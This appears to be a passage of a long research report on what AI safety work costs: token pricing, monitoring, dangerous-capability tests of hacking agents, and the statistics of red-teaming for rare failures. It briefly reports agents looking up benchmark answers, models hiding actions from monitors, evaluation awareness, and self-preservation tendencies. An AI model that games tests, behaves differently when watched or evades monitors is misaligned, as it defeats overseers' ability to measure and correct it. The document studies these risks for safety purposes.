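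Customers also switched to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, according to Ramp data reported by Roytburg (2026) in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, credits a move to open models, whose weights anyone can download. That move cannot explain the fall in Ramp's index, because the index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform use open or Chinese models.

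List prices also fell. Roytburg reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that Anthropic announced cuts in August. From August 1 to early September, the average price businesses paid fell by 38% at OpenAI, to 48 cents per million tokens, and by 22% at Anthropic, to 90 cents. Zhu had found little price-cutting on existing models up to July, so these cuts may mark a change in how the companies compete.

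That kind of price cut lowers the cost of monitoring immediately, because nobody has to switch models and test the replacement. If the $0.20 Luna price in the worked example already includes the cut, the monitoring that costs $0.08 per completed task would have cost $0.40 before it.

### Can prices stay this low?

Token prices fell in 2026, but the cost of renting the graphics processors that run AI models rose. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), Phillips concludes that it costs companies more to provide AI than they can charge for it, and that the gap is widening. If so, safety budgets that assume today's prices depend partly on investors' willingness to cover losses. Nils H. Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, similarly expected the curve showing the thirteenfold fall to look much flatter if it included the developers' losses.

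A processor can also produce more in each hour, so the two price trends do not prove this by themselves. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. If rents rose by a fifth in such a year, the same performance would still cost 60% less. Hardware is improving too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that the industry's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

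Open models offer a better test of whether costs are falling, because any company with enough processors can host them, and competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year among open models and 5.3 among all models, which suggests that most of the decline reflects lower costs. In maths, the price fell by a factor of 4.7 a year among open models and 11.7 among all models. Much of that larger decline may have come from thinner profit margins or from selling at a loss, neither of which can continue indefinitely.

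If developers had to double their prices to cover their costs, the price of a fixed level of capability would return to its starting point in about three months at Roodman's rate of decline, five months at a fivefold yearly fall, and about 16 months at Zhu's rate. For monitoring, below-cost pricing is therefore mostly a risk to the current year's budget, unless Zhu's slower rate is right. For tests on frontier models, no falling price would offset the increase.

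Evaluators who rent processors directly already pay the rising price. They include anyone who hosts an open model as a monitor or runs tests that need a lot of processor time, such as MLE-bench. A cut in OpenAI's token prices doesn't lower what they pay for processors.

### Which price does a safety check pay?

Once a monitor is good enough for its job, its operator can switch to the cheapest model that still does the job, so the relevant price is the fixed-capability price. CatalystNeuro describes a similar task outside safety, in which a model reads about ten thousand scientific papers and decides whether each one reused a certain kind of data. A full pass costs a little over $100, compared with several thousand dollars at March 2026 prices. The cost of checking ten thousand short transcripts for one specific kind of misconduct would probably fall similarly.

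Evaluators testing a new model have to pay the frontier price, because a cheaper model with last year's abilities cannot show them what the new one can do. Reasoning models make this harder, because they tend to do better the more an evaluator spends on running them. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* presents this as a challenge for preparing for the next generation of AI. Epoch AI has also argued that high inference costs might not last, since any given capability soon gets cheaper. That helps people who want to use the capability, but by the time it is cheap, evaluators have a newer model to test.

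The difference greatly affects the worked example from the previous section. The table below holds the number of tests and tasks constant for a year and applies the frontier price to the half of the testing bill spent on tokens. The second column uses the lower end of the published rates, and the third uses Roodman's thirteenfold fall with the fastest frontier rise.

| Cost per completed task | Now | Monitor 5× cheaper, frontier 3× dearer | Monitor 13× cheaper, frontier 18× dearer |
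|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release, tokens | $0.10 | $0.30 | $1.80 |
| Tests before release, people | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Monitoring | $0.08 | $0.016 | $0.006 |
| Human review | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Total | $0.30 | $0.436 | $1.926 |

Applying a tenfold price cut to every token gave a total of $0.138. With separate prices for monitoring and testing, the total rises in both cases, even though monitoring becomes almost free. The last column is close to a worst case, because it applies the fastest rise on any of three benchmarks to a whole testing programme and leaves out the cheaper models that often do part of the work, such as the small judge in PaperBench. A developer testing its own model pays for computing time rather than the list price, so its costs may rise more slowly than an outside evaluator's.

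Monitoring keeps its price advantage only while monitors don't need to become more capable. If agents get better at hiding what they do, or their work becomes too difficult for an older model to follow, the developer will need a stronger monitor. A monitor that has to match the newest agents would also cost close to the frontier price.

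## Why do tests of dangerous capabilities cost more while tokens cost less?

Evaluators pay frontier prices because they have to test the newest models, and their bills are growing because each run has to go on for longer. A model that fails to break into a network after 2 million tokens may succeed after 30 million, so an evaluator who stops the run at 2 million could wrongly report that the model can't do it.

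### Recent bills

The best-documented cost of testing agents is still the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, calculated this figure for nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service, using token prices from September 24, 2025. The leaderboard has since grown from 21,730 runs to 26,597, but the team has paused adding new models, according to Princeton University's *HAL*, so it has no cost figure for the latest ones.

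Costs vary widely around the average of less than $2 a run. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found that one software repair task on the leaderboard cost from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort. A full run of GAIA, a set of 165 questions that combine web search with reasoning, cost a median of $140 and a maximum of $2,829 before any caching discount. Higher spending often didn't improve scores. In a web-browsing test described in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

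The same article puts the cost of a full PaperBench evaluation at about $9,500 for one agent, most of it for the attempts by OpenAI's o1. Because many groups could not afford this, OpenAI also made a version that costs about $4,200, in which the agent writes the code but nobody runs it. Both figures are based on o1, a model from 2024. The cost for a current model could be quite different, since o1's prices no longer apply and newer agents work for longer.

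More recent figures come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per Index task at its highest effort setting. Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%, but the new model still cost 20% more than Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests with harder ones, and Fable 5.1 then cost $13.04 per task. Part of the increase may come from a change in how Artificial Analysis averages costs. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) divided the total cost by the number of tasks, while its current method gives some tests more weight than others.

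The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is cleaner because both were run on the new set of tests. Anthropic charges a fifth less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. The cost per task still doubled, to $26.54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

The evaluator's choice of effort setting matters about as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per Index task at low effort, where it scored 35, and $10.04 at maximum effort, where it scored 58. An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities can't rely on the cheap setting, but the most expensive one isn't always the strongest. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task on a coding test at high effort and $44.70 at maximum effort, where it scored lower than at the next setting down. An evaluator may therefore have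 to pay for tests at several settings to be sure of seeing a model's best performance.

### What a small token budget hides

Most evaluations set one token budget and report one score. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined how much that score depends on the budget (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). They gave up to 12 models much larger budgets than usual on seven benchmarks, with five independent runs of each task.

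The researchers tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. For hacking, they reused runs that AISI had already collected. In those runs, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a system and retrieve hidden text, and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps. Token limits ranged from 5 million for expert questions to 50 million for capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million for The Last Ones.

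An agent needs some help to use that many tokens. On the five main benchmarks, the program replaced the older part of a run's history with a summary once the history passed 130,000 tokens, so that the agent could keep going. Agents could also submit another answer after a wrong one, up to 999 times, unless a judge model found that they were repeating themselves. In half of the runs on those benchmarks, the program told the agent whether each answer was right.

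For each run, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. A run that succeeded after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 10 million and a success at 20 million. One set of runs at the largest budget therefore also gives the success rate at every smaller budget, at no extra cost.

The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the high end of what published evaluations typically allow to the study's limit.

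| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

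The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, reports a gain of about 25% on them, but measures it from a starting budget of 1 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. An agent can't check its answers to medical questions this way. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

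Hacking tasks do allow that kind of checking, and the effect there was large. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI estimates it would take a human expert around 20 hours.

AISI also converts these results into time horizons at an 80% success rate, whereas METR's standard measure uses 50%. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on capture-the-flag tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a small budget cuts them off first. Small budgets also make progress look slower than it is. Over the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens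 than at 2.5 million.

Larger budgets used to matter less. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, explained that older models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Evaluators who kept their old limits saved money, but they cut off runs that had become worth funding.

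Newer models use fewer tokens on tasks they can solve in four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues could measure this. This makes last year's tests cheaper to repeat, but it has much less effect on total spending, because evaluators learn little from tasks that models already solve easily and have to spend their money on harder ones.

McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent program, so a better one might get better results from the same models. The evidence that tests need tens of millions of tokens is strong for hacking and much weaker elsewhere. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue on all software tasks. Neither study tested models on biological weapons, where an agent usually can't check its work by running it.

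### The price of one long run

At the prices Franzen lists for November 2026, a run of 50 million tokens on Fable 5.2 costs about $39 with caching and about $415 without it. Both figures assume that output is about 1% of input, as in Artificial Analysis's tests, where Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion input tokens and generated 275 million. The run then has about 49.5 million input tokens and 480,000 output tokens. For the cached figure, the table assumes that 1 million of the input tokens are new and the rest are reread from the cache, which is roughly what would happen if each call carried 100,000 tokens of history and added 2,000.

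| | Fable 5.2, no caching | Fable 5.2, with caching | Opus 5.5, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input at full price | $396 | | |
| New text stored in the cache | | $10 | $5 |
| Text reread from the cache | | $9.70 | $9.70 |
| Output | $19.20 | $19.20 | $9.60 |
| Total | $415 | $39 | $24 |

These totals are for runs that use the whole budget. A run costs less if the agent succeeds early and stops. In March, AISI said its own runs with this limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so $39 for a full-length run on a newer model is plausible.

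Almost anyone can afford one run, but the number of runs makes the tests expensive. Running each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times, for a total of 355 runs, would cost up to $14,000 on Fable 5.2 with caching and about $147,000 without it. At the old limit of 2.5 million tokens, the cost with caching would be about $700. Even if evaluators benefited from Roodman's thirteenfold yearly fall in prices, offsetting the twentyfold increase from $700 to $14,000 would take 14 months.

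The extra money also buys less and less. AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so reaching 35% would take nearly 100 million tokens, and reaching 40% nearly 200 million. If the price of tokens halves, an evaluator who spends the same amount will measure a success rate only about five points higher.

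Irregular proposes using cost per success, a measure much like cost-of-pass, to help choose the budget. Cost per success starts high because very short runs rarely succeed. It falls as runs get longer, then eventually rises again as agents use tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. An evaluator who stops at the lowest point gets the most successes for the money, and the cost there is a sensible guide to what hacking with AI would cost an economical criminal. A government with a larger budget would continue past that point, so an evaluator worried about governments should test beyond it too.

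### Why one run of each task isn't enough

Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators have to repeat their tests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran most configurations only once, but estimated that running everything eight times would cost $320,000, which is closer to the price of a reliable result. Eight PaperBench evaluations of a single agent would cost about $76,000.

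Repeating a test can change the result substantially. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a customer service benchmark on which an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs of a task. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight runs less than 2% of the time. The agent therefore seems to have handled some tasks very reliably and others erratically, which a single run of each task can't reveal.

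Evaluators testing for danger usually need to detect rare successes, because an attacker can try again after a failure and one success in many attempts may be enough to do harm. If an agent fails all five runs of a hacking task, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is 5%, an evaluator needs 45 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success, which costs about $1,750 for that task at the cached Fable 5.2 price.

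Several short runs can't replace one long run, at least on the tasks that most resemble real work. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the whole budget with ten runs using a tenth each. Splitting the budget raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised the rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did worse. Evaluators of recent models may therefore have to pay for repeated long runs.

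### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Before evaluators began testing agents, they had found ways to make testing much cheaper. HELM, a large suite of question-and-answer tests from 2022, cost about $100,000 to run on 30 models. Researchers later found they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another team reduced a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions and estimated the full score to within about 2%. These tests contained thousands of short questions, many of which separated strong models from weak ones in the same way, so evaluators could drop most of them with little loss of accuracy.

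Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks that can be dropped. They usually contain dozens or hundreds of tasks, each requiring a long run with an uncertain outcome. Results on one task are also a poor guide to results on another. Ndzomga compared how agents did on pairs of tasks within eight benchmarks, and the average correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. If two tasks measure different things, dropping one loses information.

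His own method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solve a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. A task that half of agents solve gives nearly three times as much information as one that a tenth solve. The method removes 44% to 70% of tasks, which makes a benchmark roughly 2 to 3.5 times smaller.

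Some newer methods do better. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that running 15 tasks per benchmark would cut the cost by 82% while keeping a 0.93 correlation with the full ranking. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, needed only 50 of the 295 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark to preserve the ranking. For OSWorld2, however, it needed 52 of 63, which saves little.

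All of these methods aim to preserve rankings, which makes them much less useful for safety. A ranking helps a company choose between two agents, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs to know whether a model can do a particular thing, and its rank among hackers doesn't settle that. Ndzomga found that his shortened tests ranked agents well even when the agents ran on an unfamiliar program, but their predictions of actual scores were much less robust. At best, the tests explained 90% of the variation in scores, but this fell to 65% for agents on an unfamiliar program and to 54% in another of his trials.

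Ndzomga's rule also drops every task that fewer than 30% of earlier agents could solve. On a hacking benchmark, a newly dangerous model would first stand out on those tasks. He recommends going back to the full benchmark at major changes in capability, but evaluators don't know that one has happened until they run the hard tasks.

### Can a cheap run predict an expensive one?

If success rises steadily with the logarithm of the token budget, an evaluator could in principle test a model with up to 5 million tokens and extrapolate its success rate at 50 million. AISI suggested this in March. Its later post still lists such extrapolation as an open question, and AISI is developing methods for it.

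An average over many tasks might be predictable in this way, but a single hard task gives the evaluator no trend to extrapolate. There were no complete solutions of The Last Ones at 5, 10 or 20 million tokens from which to predict one at 30 million. Counting how many of its 32 steps an agent completes would help only if progress on the early steps is a good guide to progress on the late ones. Data from older models may not help much, because newer models gain more from each increase in budget, and AISI found that they do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

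*EarlyEval* (2026) instead predicts the outcome while a run is in progress and stops the run once the result seems clear. This is easier on a benchmark than in ordinary use because the evaluator has the correct answers and the records of earlier agents on the same tasks. It should work well for an agent that is obviously repeating the same steps without making progress. But a predictor trained on agents that rarely recovered after 10 million tokens could stop a new agent that would have recovered at 20 million, which would reintroduce the error that larger budgets were meant to fix.

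AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more tokens don't let a model complete any new tasks. This could save other evaluators from paying for tokens that don't change the results, though someone would still have to pay for the first long runs to find that point.

### Who can pay

These sums are small for a developer. The $14,000 set of hacking tests adds about a seventh of a cent to each of the 10 million completed tasks in the worked example. The example's $1 million budget for testing tokens would buy about 70 such sets. Higher test bills will therefore hardly change the safety cost per completed task for a popular model, although they could matter for one that few people use.

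An outside evaluator has no completed tasks over which to spread the cost of testing. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk given less than a year after the first reasoning models appeared, Ben Cottier estimated that thorough and timely testing might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. That is plausible at current prices. Suppose an evaluator tests ten new models a year in five areas of risk, each as expensive to test as the capture-the-flag tasks, and runs each test ten times instead of five. With caching, the tokens would cost about $1.4 million a year, excluding staff.

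Cottier argues that expensive tests are worth the money because prices later fall. Few people can afford a new capability at first, but a test today can show what many people will be able to afford in a year or two, while there is still time to prepare. The $39 run would cost $3 a year later at Roodman's rate, or about $8 if prices fell fivefold a year. An evaluator could save money by waiting, but would then learn of the danger at about the same time as the people who might exploit it.

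The argument is strongest for capabilities that are expensive to use. A criminal who wants to break into one network doesn't need 355 runs and can already afford $39, so for such attacks the warning may come too late however quickly evaluators work. Harder tasks give evaluators more time. AISI mentions a test by Epoch AI in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At the rates above, that many tokens would cost about $780 with caching and $8,300 without, and a project that needed many attempts could easily cost $100,000 or more. If the price falls thirteenfold, far more people could afford such a project.

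Many of the groups best placed to give an independent warning can't afford the tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an article associated with the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes the sharing of test results, warns that academics, journalists and even government safety institutes now lack the money for tests they have the technical ability to run. A single run of the GAIA benchmark can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. If only developers can afford reliable tests, the public has to trust the results that developers report.

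The coalition wants evaluators to publish full records of their runs in a common format, so that others can study them without paying for the same runs again. It has built a format called Every Eval Ever, with software that converts results from widely used testing programs. Full records can reveal problems that scores don't show. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search some of the logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online and others that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found a fault that invalidated the results from one agent program.

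The article claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all compression techniques combined. That seems too strong, since using a result twice halves its cost, while the article reports savings from compression of a factor of 2 to 3.5. Shared records do preserve actual scores, however, which shortened tests often fail to do.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are the hardest to share because a full record of a successful attack shows how to repeat it, and a published test can end up in the next model's training data. AISI and Irregular keep their hacking tasks private, and Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its Index on private tests or withheld answers. AISI shares its work on token budgets with international partners, which is probably the more realistic approach, though it would help government institutes much more than academics or journalists.

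Testers also need access to the right model, which money alone doesn't secure. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to anyone but reserves Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards, for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. In Artificial Analysis's general tests of Fable 5.1, the weaker models that take over flagged requests wrote about 4% of the output. The share would presumably be far higher on a hacking test, so an outsider with an ordinary account could pay full price for results that partly measure the weaker models. AISI avoided this problem with Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it a version to test.

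The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, signatories agree to give their evaluation teams adequate computing budgets, including enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. After release, they are supposed to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards.

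Free access would remove the largest item in the bills above, but the code doesn't define "adequate" in tokens or dollars. A developer could decide that 2.5 million tokens per task was adequate for a hacking test, and would then report a time horizon of 2 hours for a model that can reach 14 hours.

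## Can cheap sampling make red-teaming exhaustive?

If a model breaks into a network once during an evaluation, the evaluator knows that it can. Red-teamers looking for rare misbehaviour have a harder job, because a model that behaves well in 10,000 conversations may still do harm in the next 10,000. Popular models handle billions of requests a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025), while a typical test set contains hundreds or thousands.

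Cheaper tokens let red-teamers try far more inputs, but never all of them. The small models that Wu and Hilton (2024) studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 112 trillion different three-token prompts, each roughly two words long. Trying each one once would cost $45 billion at $0.0004 an answer, the price Roodman and Bye give for GPT-5.6 Luna on exam questions. Each additional token multiplies the number of prompts by 48,262, which would cancel out more than four years of prices falling thirteenfold a year. Models' answers are also usually partly random, so a harmless answer to a prompt doesn't rule out a harmful one later.

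Red-teamers can instead sample inputs at random and use the results to put an upper limit on how often the model fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and a red-teamer draws n requests independently at random. The chance that every answer is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, the red-teamer sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

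(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n clean trials, the red-teamer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the side effects of medical treatments, recommends it for samples of more than 30. The rule is too crude for very small samples. For the agent that failed all five runs of a hacking task, it gives an upper limit of 60% on the success rate, but the exact limit is 45%.

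A single failure in n samples raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. If one of 3 million sampled answers were harmful, a red-teamer could be confident only that the rate is below 1.6 in a million.

The table shows the cost of clean tests for two kinds of trial, a short exam answer from Luna and an agent task at $1.29. The $1.29 is the median cost of GPT-5's successful runs on METR tasks that take people one to two hours. Counting failed runs would probably raise that figure.

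| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Short answers at $0.0004 | Agent tasks at $1.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $1.20 | $3,870 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $120 | $387,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $1,200 | $3.87 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $1.2 million | $3.87 billion |

In the worked example, where people complete 10 million tasks, the $1,200 test would add about a hundredth of a cent to each task. The $3.87 million test would add 39 cents, more than the example's total safety spending of 30 cents per task. Even a limit of one harmful run in a million would still allow up to 20 harmful runs across the example's 20 million attempts.

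Making the limit ten times tighter costs ten times as much. If the price of testing a model fell thirteenfold a year, the same budget would buy a limit about thirteen times tighter each year. But red-teamers who test a new model pay the frontier price, which has been rising. Three million answers as short as Luna's would cost about $40,000 in output tokens on Claude Fable 5.2, or $20,000 at Anthropic's half-price rate for requests that can wait.

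### What aircraft software taught engineers

Engineers faced this problem when they began putting computers in control of aircraft. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testing for such a rate would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years, and builders could rarely afford more than ten copies.

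Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last of 17 bugs in a small program would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years at a thousand times normal speed. Time is much less of an obstacle for language models, because a provider can run huge numbers of copies in parallel. At $0.0004 each, 22 billion short answers would cost $8.8 million, which a large developer could afford.

The other difficulty is that the test still has to be larger than the use it is meant to cover. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that if an observer starts with no idea how often a system fails and then sees it run for some period without failing, they should expect only an even chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is about n/(n + m).

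After 3 million clean trials, the chance that none of the 20 million attempts in the worked example causes harm is only 13%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 380 million clean trials, 19 times the number of attempts. Those trials would cost $152,000 as short answers and about $490 million as agent tasks, which is more than any developer would spend on testing an agent that costs $26 million to run.

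Good reasons to trust a system before testing it can make an observer more confident, but they have to be very strong to matter at these rates. Littlewood and Strigini consider engineers who want a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand, and find that the engineers essentially have to believe in the million hours before they start testing. A developer's record provides only a little support. If all nine of a company's previous models had been safe, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a record of n successes, (n + 1)/(n + 2), would put the chance that the tenth is safe at 91%. Even that figure assumes that the tenth model resembles the others, but developers release new models because they can do new things.

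Repairs add to the testing needed. If a developer retrains a model to remove a failure that a red-teamer found, the earlier clean trials were run on a different model. Littlewood and Strigini note that a faulty repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, and that engineers can regain their confidence only by running the repaired version for a long time. Faults also get harder to find as testing continues, since the common ones appear first. In one command and control system they examined, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold.

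In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their argument and found that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive testing feasible. As a result, other doubts had become more important, such as whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. Cheap tokens are likewise making very extensive red-teaming feasible and these other doubts more important.

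### How a clean result can mislead

In red-teaming, the oracle is usually a judge model. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers, 3 million trials with no alarms put the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers at two in a million instead of one. A red-teamer can make up for this by doubling the sample, as long as the judge misses failures at random. But if the judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, a larger sample won't reveal it. The guide to medical side effects similarly advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

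Red-teamers can test a judge by giving it harmful answers that people have already labelled. The rule of three applies here too, so a judge that catches all 100 examples probably misses fewer than 3% of similar ones. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take 3,000 labelled examples, and people have to check those labels. People also have to review false alarms, which could easily cost more than the sampling.

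Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they can miss the same harmful answers. If three judges each miss one harmful answer in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same answer only once in a million. If they all miss the same answers, the combined miss rate is still one in 100. Butler and Finelli described this problem for aircraft that run three separately written programs and take a vote among their outputs. When each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be as high as 1% if they don't. Experiments with separately written programs found that they often failed together, partly because some inputs are harder for all of them. Judges trained on similar text probably miss some of the same answers too.

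The samples may also be less independent than they look. Suppose 3 million answers consist of 1,000 answers to each of 3,000 prompts. If the model always treats a given prompt the same way, the red-teamer has tested only 3,000 cases, and the limit on failures for new prompts is one in 1,000. For weaker correlations, survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With a correlation of just 0.01, the 3 million answers are equivalent to about 273,000 independent ones, and the limit rises to around 11 in a million. New prompts therefore usually give more information for the money than repeated answers to old ones, but a model that writes prompts in bulk tends to produce many variations on the same few ideas.

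The rule also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another. They also said that nobody knew how to use tests in one setting to predict its reliability in another. If legal questions cause most of a model's failures and make up 1% of real use but only 0.1% of the test, the true failure rate could be nearly ten times the limit.

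An average over ordinary requests is even less useful against someone trying to cause harm. Wu and Hilton stress that very rare inputs can become much more common when people choose them on purpose. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a harmful output, and falling prices make them cheaper for attackers as well as red-teamers.

Finally, a model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In the worst case, the tests it recognises provide no evidence about real use. If it recognises 80% of them, at most 600,000 of 3 million clean trials count as evidence, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate of five in a million.

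When a model can recognise tests, making each test harder to recognise can be a better use of money than running more of them. Suppose a model recognises 99% of cheap tests but only 50% of tests that cost ten times as much. A budget that covers 1,000 cheap tests, 10 of them unrecognised, would cover 100 of the expensive ones, 50 of them unrecognised. Judging a red-teaming programme by its number of samples is therefore risky, because the cheapest samples may also be the easiest to recognise.

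### Forecasting failures from a smaller sample

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, have tried to learn more from each sample. A clean answer doesn't show how likely the same query is to produce a harmful one on another attempt. That chance could be one in 100 for one query and one in a billion for another, even if both have returned clean answers. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. If a red-teamer can measure it for a small set of queries, they can use the riskiest ones to roughly estimate how much riskier the worst query in a larger set would be.

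To make the forecast, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces harm 0.03% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 1.8% of the time. −log p has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will produce harm 14% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 will do so 37% of the time. A red-teamer could then expect a serious failure at that scale without having seen one.

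Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of queries that asked Claude models for harmful information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This matters because a forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

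The method also forecast power-seeking and self-preservation fairly well. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job, and forecast how strongly the worst of them would push the model towards a harmful choice. However, the tests used synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the answer a model chooses may not match what it would do as an agent.

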